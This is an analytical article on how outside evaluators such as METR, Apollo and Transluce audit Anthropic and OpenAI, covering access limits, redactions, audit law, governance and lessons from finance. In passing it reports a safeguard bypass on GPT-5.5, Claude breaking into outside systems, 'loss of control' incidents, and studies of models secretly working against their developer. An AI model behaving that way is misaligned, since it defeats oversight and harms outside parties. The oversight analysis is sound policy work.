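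METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Its published work is partial evidence against this criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. For the review, METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's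 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Redactions can still remove what readers most need. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's warning that its public report on the speed of Anthropic's research lacked some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow its research down, so readers learned METR's estimate but not why it thought the acceleration might or might not continue. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep this analysis secret, because a list of its bottlenecks would help competitors.

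An evaluator that depends on invitations also has reason to avoid offending the companies it evaluates. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It offered them a "silent exit", set a high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes chose not to make unflattering claims. If ten companies joined such an exercise, three had a serious fault, and two of those three left silently, readers would see one bad result in eight instead of three in ten.

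### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the four have these tasks:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
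| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal, which envisaged a broad survey of misalignment |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

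Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to interview more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

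None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap, which thezvi identifies, is the most serious one for anyone trying to judge the company's public statements. Apollo may find out whether a model is deceptive, but not whether OpenAI paused training for as long as it said.

The terms are still better than those of a pilot that ended in August, in which METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring but could publish only a broad summary. They could not reveal where OpenAI had made redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

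Government testers depend on developers for access, though not for money. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before the release, and OpenAI had no duty to wait until it could.

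### What six people can find

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the METR team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so each evaluator would have to follow the work of almost 900 people.

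A small team that can read only some of the relevant records is much more likely to find a pattern of careless testing than a single false date. Suppose it can read a random tenth of them. If the false date appears in only one record, the team has a 90 percent chance of missing it. If signs of careless testing appear in 20 records, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. To catch the false date reliably, the team has to know which claim to check, or an employee has to tell it where to look.

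### Audits in state law and at the White House

Illinois's SB 315 will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, which goes further than the laws in California and New York. Anthropic supported all three laws, according to The Decoder. Amodei has since argued that transparency is no longer enough and that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model after tests by qualified outsiders.

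A developer that is legally required to undergo an audit may still choose and pay the auditor. Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have required annual audits on those terms, but legislators in both states removed the requirement. If the Illinois audits follow the same model, a company could pick the most lenient firm. Even an accurate audit can be nearly useless, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework can truthfully approve a company whose framework requires very little.

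A registry could deal with bad auditors. AB 1405, a bill Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits mandated by state law, and letting the public report their misconduct. But SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, not to undergo an audit, so a registry would do little for frontier models until another law required audits of them.

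The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but weaker, since it is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to use independent outside auditors, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. If a four-month project with restricted interviews is enough to meet those commitments, the accord commits companies to much less than Altman had promised seventeen days before it. The accord could still have some effect on listed companies, because a company that falsely tells investors it has met the terms risks a securities suit.

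### Employees who report concerns

Employees know where to look for problems, but the law protects them unevenly. SB 53 protects only certain safety staff. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, so directors can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

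Federal securities law bars a listed company from punishing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes to be securities fraud, and the SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An Anthropic engineer who knows that a statement in the prospectus is false can take it to the SEC. These rules don't help a colleague who thinks the company has disclosed a danger honestly but should not accept it.

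OpenAI raised questions about the limits of such protection in the autumn, when it fired three safety researchers. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the firings were justified, but either way the remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce the risk to those who talk as long as managers did not know who they were.

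### The founders' share and OpenAI's foundation

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance profit against its mission as a public benefit corporation. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors do not owe this duty to members of the public harmed by a model.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the Trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let it elect directors who will form a majority of the board. The founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Employees have special votes, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged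 to charity, and together with the founders they can overrule the Trust. The blogger expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it as a good governance body rather than a safety body.

This structure protects a costly safety decision from impatient shareholders, but it protects much less against the founders' own mistakes, including a statement that makes the company look better than it is.

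OpenAI's structure gives people outside the business more formal power. After its reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 percent of the operating company and could appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. Delaware's attorney general obtained these terms in exchange for not opposing the reorganisation. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

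In November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If he can prove it, the court record may show whether the safety committee knew about these incidents and what it did about them.

None of these bodies appears to have a duty to approve a system card, an essay or a launch announcement, or to correct one that turns out to be wrong. The prospectus is the exception, because directors sign it and can owe damages for its errors. Anthropic has corrected at least one statement. It told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms reproduced by thezvi. The account doesn't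 mention the board or the Trust being involved. The board committees promised in the White House accord could approve and correct such statements if they had their own staff and the right to publish.

### What happened when finance tried this

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and moved the power to hire auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created a regulator, paid for mainly by a levy on listed companies, to inspect auditors.

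The evidence is strongest for the inspections. Some foreign governments refused to let the US regulator inspect their auditors, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux to compare auditors open to inspection with those who were not. He found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. The evidence for the consulting ban is weaker. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors who earned large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

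Share research had a similar conflict. Analysts at investment banks praised companies whose business their colleagues wanted. In 2003, ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, separate research from banking and stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue. Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less common and that analysts were no longer more likely to give them to their banks' clients. However, those analysts were still reluctant to publish negative opinions about clients, and recommendations became less informative overall.

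Credit ratings show what can happen when the company under review pays the reviewer. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared ratings of the same bonds and found that S&P's were lower than Moody's during those years and rose to match them after S&P began charging issuers. In the financial crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were downgraded, according to the official US inquiry. Falling house prices would have caused many of these downgrades no matter who paid for the ratings, so the earlier comparison is better evidence of how payment affects ratings.

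In an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested several remedies together. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, and many auditors reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. Auditors then falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, nobody can say which one mattered most.

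This evidence supports a few rules for checking AI developers. A developer should not choose its evaluator alone, and the evaluator's income should not depend on the verdict or on other business with the developer. Evaluators need the right to publish bad news and to note what is missing, because the analysts stayed quiet even after their pay had changed. Someone should also inspect the evaluators. The dispute at OpenAI is a good argument for allowing interviews without the developer's permission, though these studies offer no close parallel.

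| Rule | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses | No | No | No |
| Income does not depend on the developer | Yes | No | METR only, as far as is known |
| Can publish bad news and dispute redactions | Yes | Not settled | Partly |
| Can talk to staff freely | Largely | Not settled | No |
| Someone inspects the evaluator | No | No | No |

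METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest, but Anthropic invited METR and can presumably decline to renew it. A pooled fund with an independent body to assign evaluators would fix the problems in the first two rows. Its budget would be small by the industry's standards. METR's $71 million is about what Anthropic earned every nine or ten hours in the third quarter.

### Checking a six-week delay

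Anthropic's claim that it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks is a good test, because Amodei called such a delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz quotes the passage). An evaluator would need to establish when the run would have begun, when it did begin and why. The gap between the two dates is not enough, since another problem could have held up the run anyway:

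delay due to safety = actual start − earliest date on which the run could otherwise have started

Suppose Anthropic planned to start a run on 23 November but started it 42 days later, on 4 January. If the chips were not ready until 14 December, safety would account for only 21 days of the delay. These dates are invented, but chip availability could also contribute to a real delay, because Anthropic did not expect full capacity under its SpaceX contract until December. It is not public whether the next model depended on that capacity.

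| Record | What it could confirm | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training schedules and board papers from before the decision, with their edit history | The original start date | Early schedules are often too optimistic |
| Cluster reservations, suppliers' delivery records and bills | Whether the chips were ready | The same chips may have had another purpose |
| Status of the training data and code, and results of trial runs | Whether everything else was ready | Engineers may slow down once they know about a delay |
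| Memos and messages about the decision | Who decided, when and for what reason | Managers may write with later readers in mind |
| Job logs from every large cluster until the run starts | The actual start, and whether similar training went ahead under another name | Missing one cluster could hide a run |
| Lists of security and alignment work, before and after | Whether staff used the time as promised | A finished task may not have made the model safer |
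| Private interviews with the people preparing the run | Reasons that nobody wrote down | Memories fade, and staff may fear for their jobs |

Suppliers' bills deserve extra weight because another company produced them for its own purposes and Anthropic cannot edit them. In early December an evaluator could confirm only the original plan and the reasons for changing it. The length of the delay will not be known until training starts.

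METR could probably do this check under its present terms. The check does not require customers' data or the model's design, although Anthropic might withhold some memos as legally privileged. METR could then publish a short statement giving the number of days, any delay caused by hardware, and the records it had not seen, without revealing the schedule. OpenAI's assessors could not do the same for the pauses OpenAI announced in August and September, because none of their four projects covers those pauses.
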